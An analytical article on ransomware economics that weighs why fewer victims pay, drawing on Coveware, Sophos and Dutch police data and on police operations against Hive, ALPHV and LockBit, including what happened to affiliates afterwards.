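Coveware's clients pay much more than the median victim in Chainalysis's data, partly because companies rarely hire a specialist over a ransom of a few hundred dollars. The table combines Coveware's recent reports with SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Payments Dropped in Q3 2025*. The amounts for the fourth quarter of 2025 are calculated from the changes Coveware reported one quarter later.

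| Quarter | Average payment | Median payment |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | about $377,000 | $140,000 |
| Q4 2025 | about $591,000 | about $323,000 |
| Q1 2026 | $680,081 | $300,750 |
| Q2 2026 | $1,880,612 | $150,000 |
| Q3 2026 | $1,025,278 | $400,000 |

In the last two quarters the average and median payments moved in opposite directions, and then both reversed. When the median dipped early in 2026, Coveware suggested that smaller companies had become more resilient. When it rose by 167% in the third quarter, Coveware suggested that attackers were demanding more from mid-sized companies. Only about a fifth of the firm's clients pay, so each median is based on a small part of its caseload. Both explanations could be true, but swings this large may reflect little more than which companies happened to call that quarter.

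The surveys and public records again measure different victims. In Sophos's survey, the median payment fell overall, but among large companies it reached $1.54 million, the highest in three years. One in five of the large companies that disclosed both the demand and the payment paid more than the attackers had first demanded. Ransomnews found a median of $250,000 for payments that became public and $700,000 for demands that victims rejected. DCOD takes this gap as a sign that victims walk away from excessive demands. But some of the gap probably comes from bargaining, since victims who pay have usually negotiated the ransom down, while rejected demands may never have been negotiated.

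## The view that victims refuse because payment buys little

About four in five of Coveware's clients now refuse to pay, and Coveware says this is because a payment no longer buys much. In the payment rule given earlier, better recovery has lowered L0, the victim's loss if it refuses, and attackers' broken promises have raised L1, its loss if it pays.

According to Coveware, companies improved their backups and fewer of them paid, so attackers turned to double extortion. Victims then learned how little they got for the money. A company that pays to keep stolen data from being published must still notify regulators, and Coveware sees no meaningful reduction in its risk of lawsuits. Replying to the attackers has also become dangerous, because some gangs then harass the company's executives. Their methods include swatting, a hoax emergency call that sends armed police to someone's home. Specialist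 privacy lawyers increasingly start from the position that the client will not pay.

The account suits Coveware, which sells advice to victims. But parts of it can be checked against other evidence, including police files.

### A key can be tested and a deletion cannot

A victim can test a decryption key before buying it. *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025) quotes a negotiation in which the Akira group asked for $1 million and invited the victim to upload two or three encrypted files as proof that it could unlock them. The purchase can still go wrong. In January 2020 a gang using Dharma, a type of ransomware with a good record of working keys, vanished for weeks while negotiating with one of Coveware's clients. The gang later said a virus had sickened its whole team. Coveware thought this was a bad excuse at the time, but now thinks the gang probably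 had an early case of COVID-19.

Victims cannot test a promise of deletion in this way, so they have to rely on the attacker's interest in protecting its reputation. Economists have studied this interest, notably Anna Cartwright and Edward Cartwright in a 2019 paper on ransomware and reputation. Meurs and colleagues summarise the theory as saying that a group that regularly cheats its victims loses credibility and therefore future ransoms, so cheating should be rare.

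The argument works only if later victims find out. Suppose that an attacker gains g by cheating and would lose future profits worth V if word got around, and that the chance of this is d. Cheating pays when

g > d × V

A hypothetical group with $5 million of future profit at stake gains almost nothing by withholding a key, since sending it costs nothing and the victim would notice at once if it didn't arrive. Secretly selling a copy of the stolen data might bring in $100,000. If the chance of discovery is 1%, the expected loss of future profit is $50,000, so the group does better by selling. Using the copy to make a second demand is riskier, because the victim then learns that the data still exists. A group that is new or plans to close soon has less future profit at stake, and so less reason to keep its promises.

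Victims also struggle to tell which kind of group they face. *Should the Ransomware be Paid?* (2020) uses a game-theoretic model with different types of attacker, and points out that victims cannot tell the type from the size of the demand.

### How often the promises fail

Before 2024, many lawyers and incident responders thought it fairly safe to pay LockBit to delete stolen data, because the group had a strong financial incentive to keep its word. When police seized its servers, they found data from victims who had paid. Coveware concludes that these victims never received what they paid for, and that it took years for anyone to find out. The discovery proves that LockBit kept the data, but not that it published or sold it. Many victims may still have got what they wanted most, which was to keep their files out of public view, but payment had only reduced the risk of exposure they thought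 it had removed.

Two cases from June 2026 went worse. In one, a new group called Icarus broke into Klue, a software company, and stole business contacts, sales messages and pricing details belonging to many of its customers. Someone reportedly paid to have the data deleted, but a separate criminal group still had the victims' names and samples of the data, and the customers remained exposed to extortion. The case is weaker evidence than it looks because Coveware says only that a payment was "purportedly" made.

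The other victim was MIP Holdings, a South African technology company. According to Rebecca Moody of Comparitech, a firm that tracks ransomware attacks, MIP paid The Gentlemen to delete its data, but the group later began adding MIP's clients to its leak site to get ransoms from them too (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). If she is right, this is the clearest failure of the three, because the group that took the money broke the promise itself.

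A victim who pays for secrecy relies on the gang's computer security as well as its honesty. Silent Ransom Group's internal chats leaked in 2026, and according to Coveware the chats identified several victims who had paid to keep their incidents private. Help Net Security reported that in September 2026 the ShinyHunters group defaced the leak site of its rival Clop, claimed to have taken internal logs and private keys, and demanded money and a public apology.

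These cases became known because something went wrong, so they can't show how often payment fails. The best count comes from Meurs and colleagues, who used Dutch police files and an incident-response firm's records to examine 481 successful attacks on organisations between 2019 and the start of 2023. Of the 119 victims who paid, three (2.5%) never received a key and eight (6.7%) received one that was late or worked badly. Nine (7.6%) faced a further demand.

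None of those further demands concerned data that the attackers had failed to delete. Usually the attacker claimed that the first payment had covered only some of the servers. One company paid €10,000 in 2021, and the attacker then said this was the price per server, which would bring the total to about €1.3 million. The company refused and spent between €2.5 million and €3.5 million on recovery. (The researchers altered the amounts slightly to protect the victims.) A manufacturer that had received only one of three keys got the other two by warning the attacker that withholding them would damage his reputation.

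Meurs and colleagues conclude that attackers mostly honour their agreements. The evidence is good for decryption keys but much thinner for deletion of stolen data. *Ransomware Economics*, an earlier paper by Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues on the same attacks, recorded only 35 payers with confirmed data theft. Even if one in twelve such payers later faced a demand over undeleted data, a sample of 35 would contain no such case about 5% of the time. The files also end before most of today's theft-only groups appeared, and they would not show a copy that sat unnoticed on a criminal's server.

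The same files cast doubt on a common official warning that paying can make another attack more likely. The Australian government advises victims never to pay partly for this reason, according to *Victim decision making during ransomware attacks* (2026), published by the Australian Institute of Criminology. In the Dutch cases, 17 victims were attacked again, but nobody who paid the first time was infected again within a year. The two victims reinfected within days had refused to pay and had restored their backups without first cleaning their systems.

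Victims that refuse to pay can also suffer visible harm. In 2026, the state government of Berlin refused to pay the Rhysida group 30 bitcoin, and the group published almost six terabytes of data, including citizens' personal information. The Swiss train maker Stadler Rail refused to pay 10 million francs, and the Everest group leaked 201 gigabytes of data. Payment might have prevented these leaks, at least for a while. The claim that payment buys little is strongest when the victim would have to disclose the theft anyway, and weakest when publication is the main harm, as it was for the law firms that paid Silent Ransom Group.

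### Clop's five mass thefts

Clop has repeated the same kind of theft for years, which makes it unusually easy to see how victims' behaviour has changed. Each time, the group exploited a previously unknown flaw in widely used business software to copy data from as many organisations as it could before anyone noticed. It then demanded money from each one without encrypting anything.

| Software | Year | Organisations affected | Coveware's finding on payment |
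|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion | 2021 | More than 100 | Close to 25% paid |
| GoAnywhere | 2023 | 100 to 150 | Close to 20% paid |
| MOVEit | 2023 | 2,000 to 3,000, some indirectly | About 2.5% paid |
| Cleo | 2024 | Several hundred | No payers among its cases |
| Oracle E-Business Suite | 2025 | – | Among the lowest engagement of any Clop campaign |

Coveware bases its statistics only on cases it handled. The three percentages are its estimates for whole campaigns, while the Cleo result is a count of its own cases. A small caseload could include no payers even if some victims of the campaign paid. If Coveware had advised 20 Cleo victims, for example, and the true payment rate was 14%, there would be about a 5% chance that none of the 20 paid. For Oracle, Coveware compares the campaign with earlier ones but gives no rate.

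The drop in the payment rate from GoAnywhere to MOVEit is also less dramatic than the percentages suggest. The campaigns were only a few months apart, which is little time for companies to change their minds about paying. MOVEit's total includes organisations that the theft affected only indirectly, and some of them may never have received their own demand. Coveware's figures imply 50 to 75 payers for MOVEit (2.5% of 2,000 to 3,000 organisations) and 20 to 30 for GoAnywhere, so Clop may well have collected from more victims in the MOVEit campaign despite its far lower payment rate.

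Coveware attributes the poor results of MOVEit and Cleo to the fact that many MOVEit victims could work out for themselves what Clop had taken, and that the Cleo data was not very sensitive. Oracle victims, however, generally could not reconstruct the theft, and the stolen data was often commercially sensitive. Coveware would have expected many of them to negotiate in 2021, but few did in 2025. Oracle is therefore the best evidence in the series that attitudes have changed, even without a percentage. Other groups that copied the method, such as those behind the 2024 thefts from customers of the data-storage company Snowflake, also found that most victims would not pay.

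Clop has continued its attacks. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Cl0p Ransomware Group Names Over 40 Victims of PTC Windchill Campaign* that by August 2026 the group had named more than 40 organisations, including Shell and Philips, in a new campaign against users of Windchill, a program for managing product designs. One explanation is that a single large payment can cover the cost of a software flaw, if flaws still cost a few hundred thousand dollars, as the one in Accellion's software reportedly did.

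### Payment rates for stolen data alone

Coveware reported that 19% of victims paid in cases of data theft alone in the third quarter of 2025, a record low at the time. The rate fell to a new record low of 15% in the second quarter of 2026, then rose slightly the next quarter.

If a promise of deletion is nearly worthless and a key is useful, the gap between these cases and the rest ought to be large. It was small, at least in 2025. Coveware's overall rate in the third quarter of that year was 23%, and it confirmed encryption in nearly nine out of ten incidents. Taking the share as 90%, the payment rate among victims of encryption was

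(23% − 0.1 × 19%) ÷ 0.9 ≈ 23%

which is only about four points above the rate for theft alone.

If victims of encryption had still paid at the 85% rate usually quoted for 2019, the overall rate in that quarter would have been about 78%. The shift to theft-only attacks can therefore explain only a small part of the decline up to 2025. Most of the decline came from victims who refused to pay even though attackers had encrypted their systems. This suggests that better recovery mattered more than attackers' broken promises, although a victim of double extortion may refuse for both reasons.

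Coveware predicted in February 2026, and again in October, that attackers would return to encryption because it puts more pressure on victims. So far, however, the shift in its own cases has mostly been towards data theft without encryption. Attackers may accept the lower payment rate because data theft is quicker.

### What predicted payment in Dutch cases

In *Ransomware Economics*, Meurs and colleagues tried to separate the influences on a victim's decision. They started with 525 attacks that victims reported to the Dutch police and 116 from the incident-response firm. Removing duplicates, failed attacks and attacks on individuals left the 481 cases that they later reused, of which 382 had enough information for the statistical analysis.

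Most victims pay nothing, and a few pay enormous sums, which makes a single equation for the ransom misleading. The researchers used a hurdle model, which treats payment as two steps:

E(Y) = P(Y > 0) × E(Y | Y > 0)

Y is the ransom a victim pays, counted as zero if it refuses. The expected ransom is the probability that a victim pays (p in the revenue formula) times the expected amount among those who pay (m). A factor can affect one without affecting the other. The table gives the raw payment rates, followed by the model's estimates, which hold the other recorded factors constant. The effects on the odds are calculated from the model's coefficients.

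| Factor | Raw payment rate | Odds of paying | Amount, if paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully recoverable backups | 11%, against 27% with no backups | About 27 times lower | No clear effect |
| Partly recoverable backups | 28%, against 27% with no backups | A little over half lower | No clear effect |
| Data theft | 40%, against 25% without | No clear effect | 4.4 times larger |
| Insurance | 44%, against 24% without | No clear effect | 2.8 times larger |
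| Incident-response firm only | 52%, against 21% for police only | About 24 times higher | No clear effect |

The paper's abstract gives the effect of data theft as 5.5, but the model's coefficient supports 4.4.

Backups have by far the clearest effect on refusal. They reduce the odds of payment by an estimated 8-fold to 90-fold, so the effect is large even at the low end of the range. But the backups have to survive the attack, and attackers know to look for them and delete them. Victims whose backups proved unusable paid in 58% of cases, more than twice as often as those who had never made any. Meurs and colleagues suggest that companies with valuable data are more likely to make backups, which would leave them with more to lose when the backups fail.

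After controlling for other factors, data theft did not make victims more likely to pay, but it was associated with much larger payments. The 35 payers with confirmed data theft paid about €43 million of the €50 million in the sample. Most of the criminals' income came from this small group of victims, who had two reasons to pay, and each refusal in the group cost the criminals far more than a refusal by another victim. Thirteen victims who could have restored everything from backups still paid an average of €1.5 million. They may have paid to keep stolen data from being published or to recover faster, but the paper does not establish which.

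The most likely explanation is that insurance can encourage victims either to pay or to refuse. Meurs and colleagues point out in the later paper that a policy may cover lost business as well as the ransom, so an insured company can better afford to do either. The sums at stake are larger in both cases.

In the Dutch cases, victims who hired an incident-response firm were much more likely to pay, which appears to conflict with Coveware's account that good advice leads to refusal. This is almost certainly because victims seek expert help when they can't recover on their own. As a result, nobody can measure the effect of advice by comparing the firms' clients with other victims.

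The Dutch cases don't show a steady decline in payment either. The share of victims who paid was 19% in 2019, 35% in 2020, 28% in 2021 and 27% in 2022. Coveware's rate fell over those years from a level several times as high. The police files include many victims who never thought of hiring a negotiator, whereas Coveware's early clients probably included many who hired one in order to pay. Some of the decline in Coveware's figures may therefore reflect a change in who asks for help. The Dutch data stop too early to test whether refusal has grown since 2022.

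Small businesses are poorly represented in all of this evidence. Meurs told Computer Weekly that they often doubt the police will help them, can't afford incident responders and rarely appear on leak sites.

Price also affects whether victims refuse. Meurs and colleagues estimated from the ransoms Dutch victims had paid or rejected that around 35% would have been willing to pay €100,000. A share this large means that some victims refuse because of the amount demanded. Yet in their later paper, victims paid more often when attackers opened with a high demand and then offered discounts than when they set a low fixed price. The researchers explain this by following each case through six stages, from the attacker's willingness to bargain to what happens after payment. Victims with little to lose drop out early, so those still bargaining over a large ransom are the most likely to need a deal.

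A separate set of 237 leaked or published negotiations is consistent with this. None of the 43 victims who exchanged ten or fewer messages with the attackers paid, while about 45% of those who exchanged more than 100 did. Talking may make victims more likely to pay, but those who have already decided to refuse also have little reason to keep talking.

### Why half of victims with encrypted data still pay

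The strongest evidence against Coveware's account comes from Sophos's yearly survey. In the 2026 edition, 48% of organisations whose data was encrypted paid the ransom and got data back, even though the share using backups to recover rose from 54% to 66% in a year. The longer trend looks even less consistent with Coveware's account, since the payment rate was only 26% in 2020.

| Report | Used backups | Paid and got data back | Attacks that encrypted data | Paid after encryption, out of all attacks |
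|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 56% | 26% | – | – |
| 2021 | 57% | 32% | – | – |
| 2022 | 73% | 46% | – | – |
| 2023 | 70% | 46% | 76% | 35% |
| 2024 | 68% | 56% | 70% | 39% |
| 2025 | 54% | 49% | 50% | 25% |
| 2026 | 66% | 48% | 56% | 27% |

The last column multiplies the two before it. Each edition covers roughly the previous 12 months.

Respondents could name more than one method of recovery. In 2026 the shares that used backups and that paid add up to 114%, and 2% of organisations recovered nothing, so at least 16% must have done both. A company might restore most of its systems from backups and buy a key for the rest, or pay to get running sooner. Sophos's question doesn't separate companies with complete backups from those with partial ones, a difference that mattered a great deal in the Dutch cases.

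Game theorists have long made a related point about cost. In *On the Economics of Ransomware* (2017), a company pays only if

r ≤ L ÷ b

where r is the ransom, L measures the data it stands to lose and b is its level of effort on backups. Doubling b halves the largest ransom it will pay, but a low enough demand still succeeds. The model also implies that companies take ransomware into account when choosing their backups only if they expect high ransoms, so criminals who raised their prices may have encouraged the investment that now works against them. *Winning the Ransomware Lottery* (2021) argues that restoration must be meaningfully cheaper than the ransom before victims will stop paying. Owning backups is not enough if restoring from them takes weeks. Sophos found that 72% of state and local governments with encrypted data paid, compared with 32% of retailers, and suggested that public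 bodies face more pressure to restore services quickly.

Sophos's main payment rate also leaves out organisations that stopped the attack before encryption. Measured against all attacks, payments after encryption fell from 39% in the 2024 report to 27% in the 2026 report. Between those reports, the share of attacks that encrypted data fell by a fifth, from 70% to 56%, and the share of victims with encrypted data who paid fell by a seventh, from 56% to 48%. On these figures, stopping attacks before encryption did at least as much to reduce payments as victims' refusal to pay.

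## The view that police operations broke the largest groups

In December 2023 and February 2024, police broke into ALPHV (also known as BlackCat) and LockBit, the two ransomware services that had earned the most from American victims. Payments in 2024 were about 30% lower than in 2023, and the agencies involved believe their work was a major reason. FinCEN found 267 kinds of ransomware in its reports for 2022 to 2024, but ten of them accounted for about $1.5 billion in payments. ALPHV received about $395.3 million, LockBit $252.4 million, and Hive, which police had shut down in January 2023, $96.3 million. Together, these three received 30% to 35% of all reported payments, depending on which of FinCEN's inconsistent totals one uses.

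On this view, police operations also damage trust in ransomware operators. An affiliate has to believe that an operator will pay him and protect his identity, and a victim has to believe that the operator will keep its promises before paying. If police show that an operator has lost control of its systems, both have reason to stay away. The agencies also wanted to split up the market. Laura Galante, a former cyber director at the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, said that undermining the dominant services made it harder for groups to specialise and mature, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments drop for first time in years following law enforcement disruptions*.

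Most of the evidence comes from the agencies themselves, which have an interest in reporting success, and some of their figures are easy to misread.

### Half a year inside Hive

FBI agents from Tampa, Florida, infiltrated Hive's network in late July 2022 and stayed hidden until January 2023. FBI Director Christopher Wray said they had "clandestine, persistent access" to the operators' control panel (The Record, *We hacked the hackers*). Hive had attacked more than 1,500 organisations since June 2021. The agents copied its decryption keys and gave them to victims, who could then unlock their files without paying. They supplied over 300 keys to organisations under attack and over 1,000 more to earlier victims, according to the official statement reprinted in *Justice Department Thwarts 'Hive' Ransomware Scheme* (Schmitz, 2023).

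Garland said in *Attorney General Merrick B. Garland Delivers Remarks on the Disruption of Hive* that decryption keys spared a Texas school district a ransom of $5 million, a Louisiana hospital one of $3 million and a food-services company one of $10 million. On the night of 25 January, agents seized two servers in Los Angeles where Hive kept its critical data, and took over its sites. Monaco claimed in *Deputy Attorney General Lisa O. Monaco Delivers Remarks* that investigators had "busted their business model". This was a fair description of the months before the seizure, when Hive's affiliates were still breaking into victims' systems but the FBI was giving away the keys they hoped to sell.

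The Justice Department says the operation prevented about $130 million in ransom payments, which is almost certainly too high. That would be nearly $22 million a month over six months, while Hive collected about $8 million a month in its first year, or just over $100 million in total. Elsewhere, the official statement describes the $130 million as ransom demanded, which makes more sense. Many of these victims would have refused to pay, and others would have bargained. If four in ten had paid half the original demand, the operation would have saved them $26 million. Decryption keys also could not stop Hive's affiliates from publishing stolen data, as they threatened to do.

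The Hive brand did not recover, but ransomware groups as a whole had their highest revenue in 2023. American institutions reported 77% more in ransom payments for that year than for 2022. Garland announced no arrests of Hive's members. In October 2023 a new group, Hunters International, appeared using software based largely on Hive's code, which the group said it had bought. Hunters International carried out 4.5% of the attacks outside the United States in 2024, according to *Worldwide Ransomware, 2024* (2025) by CTIIC, the US intelligence centre that analyses foreign cyber threats.

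### ALPHV and the Change Healthcare payment

By late 2023, ALPHV had attacked more than 1,000 victims, and the Justice Department ranked it as the second most prolific ransomware service in the world. On 19 December the department announced that the FBI had entered ALPHV's network, seized several of its sites and built a tool to unlock victims' files. The FBI offered the tool to over 500 victims and had by then helped dozens of them use it, saving them from ransom demands of about $68 million.

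ALPHV got one of its sites back almost at once. The FBI had collected 946 pairs of cryptographic keys for the group's sites on Tor, a network that hides where a website is located, according to *ALPHV/Blackcat ransomware group dismantled* by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. Anyone who holds the private key for a Tor address can run a site at that address. The FBI had copies of the keys but the group still had its own, so ALPHV could replace the police notice with a message to its affiliates. In the message, according to Krebs on Security (2023), ALPHV promised them 90% of each ransom and lifted its limits on targets, allowing attacks even on hospitals and nuclear power plants.

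The threat against hospitals seems to have been serious. In February 2024 the FBI and two other US agencies warned that healthcare organisations were the most common of the nearly 70 victims ALPHV had listed since mid-December. They said the threat was probably the reason. If they were right, the police operation had made the group more dangerous to healthcare organisations, at least for a while.

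The most damaging attack came that same month, when an ALPHV affiliate broke into Change Healthcare, which processes insurance claims and prescriptions for much of the American health system. Its systems went down for weeks. The company's owner, UnitedHealth Group, paid a ransom of $22 million in bitcoin, as its chief executive, Andrew Witty, later confirmed to a Senate committee. In early March the affiliate, who called himself notchy, complained on the RAMP forum that ALPHV's operators had kept the whole ransom and suspended his account. The operators then posted a fake police seizure notice on their leak site and closed the service. Britain's National Crime Agency said it had played no part in the closure.

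But notchy said he had kept the data stolen from Change Healthcare. In April RansomHub, a service that had appeared only in February, demanded a further ransom for it.

The operators had a lot to gain by cheating notchy, who would have been due $19.8 million of the $22 million on the terms ALPHV had advertised in December. To earn that much from a 10% commission, the operators would have needed their affiliates to collect another $198 million. This would have taken about a year at the pace of payments in FinCEN's reports, which cover only American institutions, and the FBI had already been inside ALPHV's network. The police operation therefore probably made an exit scam more attractive, both by making future commissions less certain and by pushing ALPHV to offer affiliates a larger share. But $22 million might have tempted the operators anyway, so the police deserve only part of the credit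 for ALPHV's end.

### The seizure of LockBit and the naming of its leader

LockBit was larger still, accounting for about 25% of all ransomware attacks in the year before police acted against it, according to the National Crime Agency's *Operation Cronos*. The agency led that operation with the FBI and partners in nine other countries. On 20 February 2024, they announced that they had taken over the group's leak site and the system its affiliates used to build attacks, and had obtained its source code. Police also arrested two people in Poland and Ukraine and froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts.

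The agency kept the leak site, where LockBit had published victims' files, running for a week. It used the site to post information about LockBit every day, including how many affiliates it had identified. In the National Crime Agency's *International investigation disrupts the world's most harmful cyber crime group*, Graeme Biggar, the agency's director general, said that the operation had damaged the group's capability and "most notably, the credibility" of a business that depended on secrecy.

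The seized records embarrassed LockBit, which had promoted itself to affiliates as a way to get rich. Affiliates had built more than 7,000 attacks between June 2022 and February 2024, and at least 2,110 victims had negotiated to some degree. But 114 of the 194 affiliates, some of whom had paid thousands to join, appeared never to have received a ransom, according to the National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*.

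Victims learned that LockBit had kept stolen data after payment and that some of its decryption keys had failed. LockBit apologized after an affiliate attacked a children's hospital in December 2022, and its administrator said he had expelled the man for breaking the rules. But the records showed that the affiliate had stayed, built 127 attacks and received several ransoms.

On 7 May 2024 the police named LockBit's administrator as Dmitry Khoroshev, a 31-year-old Russian from Voronezh. He had been so confident of his anonymity that he had offered $10 million to anyone who could identify him. The United States offered up to $10 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction, and joined Britain and Australia in imposing sanctions on him. According to the indictment described in the Justice Department's *U.S. Charges Russian National with Developing and Operating LockBit Ransomware*,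 LockBit had extracted at least $500 million in ransoms, of which Khoroshev received at least $100 million. Three months earlier, the Justice Department's *U.S. and U.K. Disrupt LockBit Ransomware Variant* had reported just over $120 million in ransoms.

The indictment also alleges that Khoroshev contacted police after the seizure, offered them his services and asked for the identities of rival operators, whom he called his enemies. No court has tested this claim. Any affiliate who believed it had good reason to leave, since an operator who would trade information with the police might also inform on his affiliates.

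LockBit was back online at a new address within days. According to Krebs on Security, it threatened that on 2 March it would publish files stolen from Fulton County, Georgia, which it said included documents from the criminal case against Donald Trump there. The county said that nobody had paid, and the deadline passed without a leak. LockBit also filled its new site with listings of old victims and of attacks by other groups.

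By May the National Crime Agency reported that LockBit's monthly attacks in Britain had fallen by 73% and that its active affiliates had dropped to 69. Comparing this with the earlier count of 194 exaggerates the fall, because the 194 had used the service at some point over many months, while the 69 had been active in a period of less than three. Payments to LockBit, which are better evidence, fell by 79% in the second half of 2024, according to Chainalysis figures in TechRepublic's *Ransomware Payments Decreased by 35% in 2024*.

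However, LockBit still ranked high in 2024 by number of claimed victims. CTIIC's figures put it first outside the United States, with 13.06% of attacks, and third within it, with 8.8%. CTIIC warns that groups often inflate the numbers on their leak sites, and LockBit had a strong reason to do so while it was trying to win back affiliates.

### What LockBit earned afterwards

In December 2024, LockBit's administrator opened a cheaper "lite" version of the affiliate panel, which anyone could join for $777. On 7 May 2025, exactly a year after police named Khoroshev, an unknown hacker broke into the panel, published its database and left the message "Don't do crime CRIME IS BAD xoxo from Prague". The leaked records cover a little over four months, ending on 29 April.

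Most ransoms were small, between $2,000 and $40,000, but a Swiss technology firm paid $2 million, according to Help Net Security's *LockBit panel data leak shows Chinese orgs among the most targeted* (2025). ITPro's *LockBit data dump reveals a treasure trove of intel* reported that the operator's 20% share came to around $456,000. That implies total ransoms of about $2.28 million, of which the other victims together paid only about $280,000.

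Khoroshev allegedly received $100 million from September 2019 to May 2024, or about $1.8 million a month. The lite panel brought LockBit's owner about $106,000 a month, roughly 94% less, and nearly 90% of that came from one victim. Registration fees added about $10,000 to $11,000 over the whole period, although LockBit had boasted of earning $100,000 a month from them.

*From Lamborghinis to Ladas*, by Gray, Manatova and colleagues, is the most thorough analysis of the leak. They found 18 ransoms on the blockchain, each followed by a commission payment within 24 hours, and checked whether the victims were real organisations. Their main result is that the share of LockBit's break-ins that led to payment fell from 54.1% before Operation Cronos to 11.5% afterwards.

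This comparison is probably wrong, although the decline is real. The 11.5% is 18 payments divided by 156 attack programs built for use against companies. The 54.1% seems to be the share of affiliates who were paid at least once, since 80 of the 148 affiliates who built attacks before the seizure received a ransom. By that measure, an affiliate who attacked 50 companies and collected from one would count as a success. If 54.1% of the 7,000 attacks had ended in payment, nearly 3,800 victims would have paid, far more than the 2,110 known to have negotiated.

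Counting affiliates in both periods gives a fairer comparison. The table combines the National Crime Agency's figures with those of Gray and colleagues.

| | June 2022 to February 2024 | December 2024 to April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates | 194 | 75 |
| Built attacks | 148 | 54 |
| Negotiated with a victim | 119 | 35 |
| Received a ransom | 80 | 10 |
| Share of attack builders who received a ransom | 54% | 19% |

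On this measure the success rate fell by about two-thirds, rather than the nearly four-fifths that Gray and colleagues report. Even this may exaggerate the decline, because affiliates in the earlier period had many more months in which to get paid, and because the lite panel attracted beginners. LockBit's administrator dismissed the panel as insignificant, but its poor results are unlikely to be a complete exception, since the 79% fall that Chainalysis measured applies to LockBit as a whole.

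Victims were also reluctant to talk. *LockBit Breach* (2025), by the security firm Compass Security, counted 208 negotiation chats, of which 16 (8%) ended in payment. In more than half of the chats, the victim never wrote to the attackers. Among the 97 victims who did, 17% paid. Compass Security jokes that the sample is far too small for solid statistics. It is hard to tell how much of this reluctance came from LockBit's damaged reputation, because these affiliates may have picked victims with little to lose.

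LockBit later recovered some of its position on leak sites. In the first quarter of 2026, LockBit, Qilin, Akira and The Gentlemen together claimed 41% of all victims, according to Check Point Research. By the third quarter, LockBit had dropped out of the ten most active groups. No comparable figures for its income have emerged since the panel leak. LockBit also ranked high in 2024, when its payments were collapsing, so its comeback on leak sites is not good evidence that its income recovered.

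### Later operations and shared suppliers

Police have continued to pursue individual groups. In February 2025, officers in Thailand arrested four Russians suspected of leading 8Base, a group that used Phobos ransomware. In July, American and European agencies seized the servers of BlackSuit. FinCEN had reports of about $143 million in payments to BlackSuit and its predecessor, Royal. Also in July, researchers at Cisco linked former BlackSuit members to a new group called Chaos.

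Other operations targeted businesses that serve many groups. Chainalysis argues that ordinary criminals and hackers linked to governments increasingly share infrastructure, which makes it an attractive target. In February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian company that had rented servers to LockBit affiliates. In November they sanctioned another Russian host, Media Land. In May 2025 a European-led campaign called Operation Endgame took down about 300 servers, many of them used by loaders, programs that infect a computer and then install other malware on it. Ransomware attackers often first gain access this way. In January 2026 the FBI seized RAMP, the forum where notchy had complained about ALPHV and the founder of The Gentlemen had complained about Qilin.

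Affiliates can quickly leave a damaged brand for another, but switching does not help them if every brand uses the same host or loader. The newer strategy of targeting these shared services is therefore more promising in theory. So far, though, there is little sign in the price of access that it has made attacks harder. If taking down loaders had made entry to victims' networks scarce, brokers should have been able to charge more, but the average price Darkweb IQ recorded fell to $439 by early 2026. Prices might have fallen even further without the operations, and attackers who no longer expected large ransoms may also have been willing to pay less.

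### Where the affiliates went

Affiliates who left LockBit and ALPHV had plenty of other groups to join. RansomHub appeared in the same month as Operation Cronos, took in affiliates from both groups and listed more victims than any other group in 2024, according to Tech Monitor. CTIIC found that use of RansomHub grew by 66% in the second half of that year. Akira, active since March 2023, also became busier in that half. RansomHub went offline in April 2025, without any announced police operation, and many of its affiliates moved to Qilin. A crew called The Gentlemen then split off from Qilin.

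Check Point Research considers this normal after a police operation. The fragmentation that Galante hoped for has also partly reversed. In early 2026, the ten largest groups' share of claimed victims was the highest since the first quarter of 2024.

CTIIC nevertheless credits the police with slowing ransomware attacks. Its worldwide count rose by 77% in 2023, from 2,593 to 4,591, but by only 15% in 2024, to 5,289. Growth of 77% was unlikely to continue whatever the police did. The slowdown was also brief, as the number of claimed victims rose by 50% in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine. That figure comes from a different count, but the difference between 15% and 50% is too large to explain by method alone.

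Research on other kinds of cybercrime suggests that such effects are often brief. *Marked for Disruption* (2021), a study of networks that spread malware, describes earlier work by Edwards and colleagues on takedowns of botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. They measured spam from the internet providers that hosted these computers and found that most takedowns had minimal effect after six weeks, although the effects lasted longer when operations included seizures.

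*Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) examined a campaign against services that flood websites with traffic for a fee. Over half of the sites seized in the first wave came back, after a median of one day, but they drew 80% to 90% fewer visitors. The total number of attacks fell for at most about six weeks. So the campaign did lasting damage to individual services, but their customers soon found the same service elsewhere.

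LockBit fits the same pattern, except that its decline lasted much longer than six weeks. More than a year after the seizure, it was still earning very little. One likely reason is that ransomware affiliates have far more to lose from choosing a bad service than someone who pays a few dollars to knock a website offline. An affiliate risks going to prison and losing his share of a ransom that may be worth millions.

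### The loss to one brand and the loss to the trade

The damage to a brand can be much larger than the damage to the trade, because affiliates may earn the same money under another name. The yearly loss to the trade is

Loss = B × f × (1 − k)

where B is what the brand used to collect in a year, f is the fraction of this that it loses and k is the share of the lost income that attackers recover through other groups. If k is 1, a takedown can ruin an operator without costing the trade anything.

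FinCEN's figures allow a rough estimate of the two groups' losses. If all the payments it attributes to ALPHV and LockBit came in evenly over 2022 and 2023, ALPHV received about $198 million a year and LockBit about $126 million. If ALPHV then lost all of that revenue in 2024 and LockBit lost 79%, their combined loss was about $300 million. FinCEN's total fell by about $366 million that year.

| Income recovered through other groups (k) | Loss to the trade | Share of the 2024 fall |
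|---|---|---|
| None | about $300m | about 80% |
| Half | about $150m | about 40% |
| Nine-tenths | about $30m | about 8% |

The first row is close to an upper limit on these assumptions, since both groups still collected some money in early 2024, including the $22 million from Change Healthcare. Nobody has measured k, but it was probably well above zero, given how quickly RansomHub grew. It was probably also below one, since attackers stayed almost as busy in 2024 but earned much less per incident.

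Poorer tools may be part of the reason. The Record reported in 2026 that Chainalysis believes the operations left behind many small, independent groups whose ransomware is badly written, so victims can often unlock their files without paying. A displaced affiliate who joins such a group loses income even if he attacks as many companies as before. Affiliates who joined Akira or Qilin presumably lost much less.

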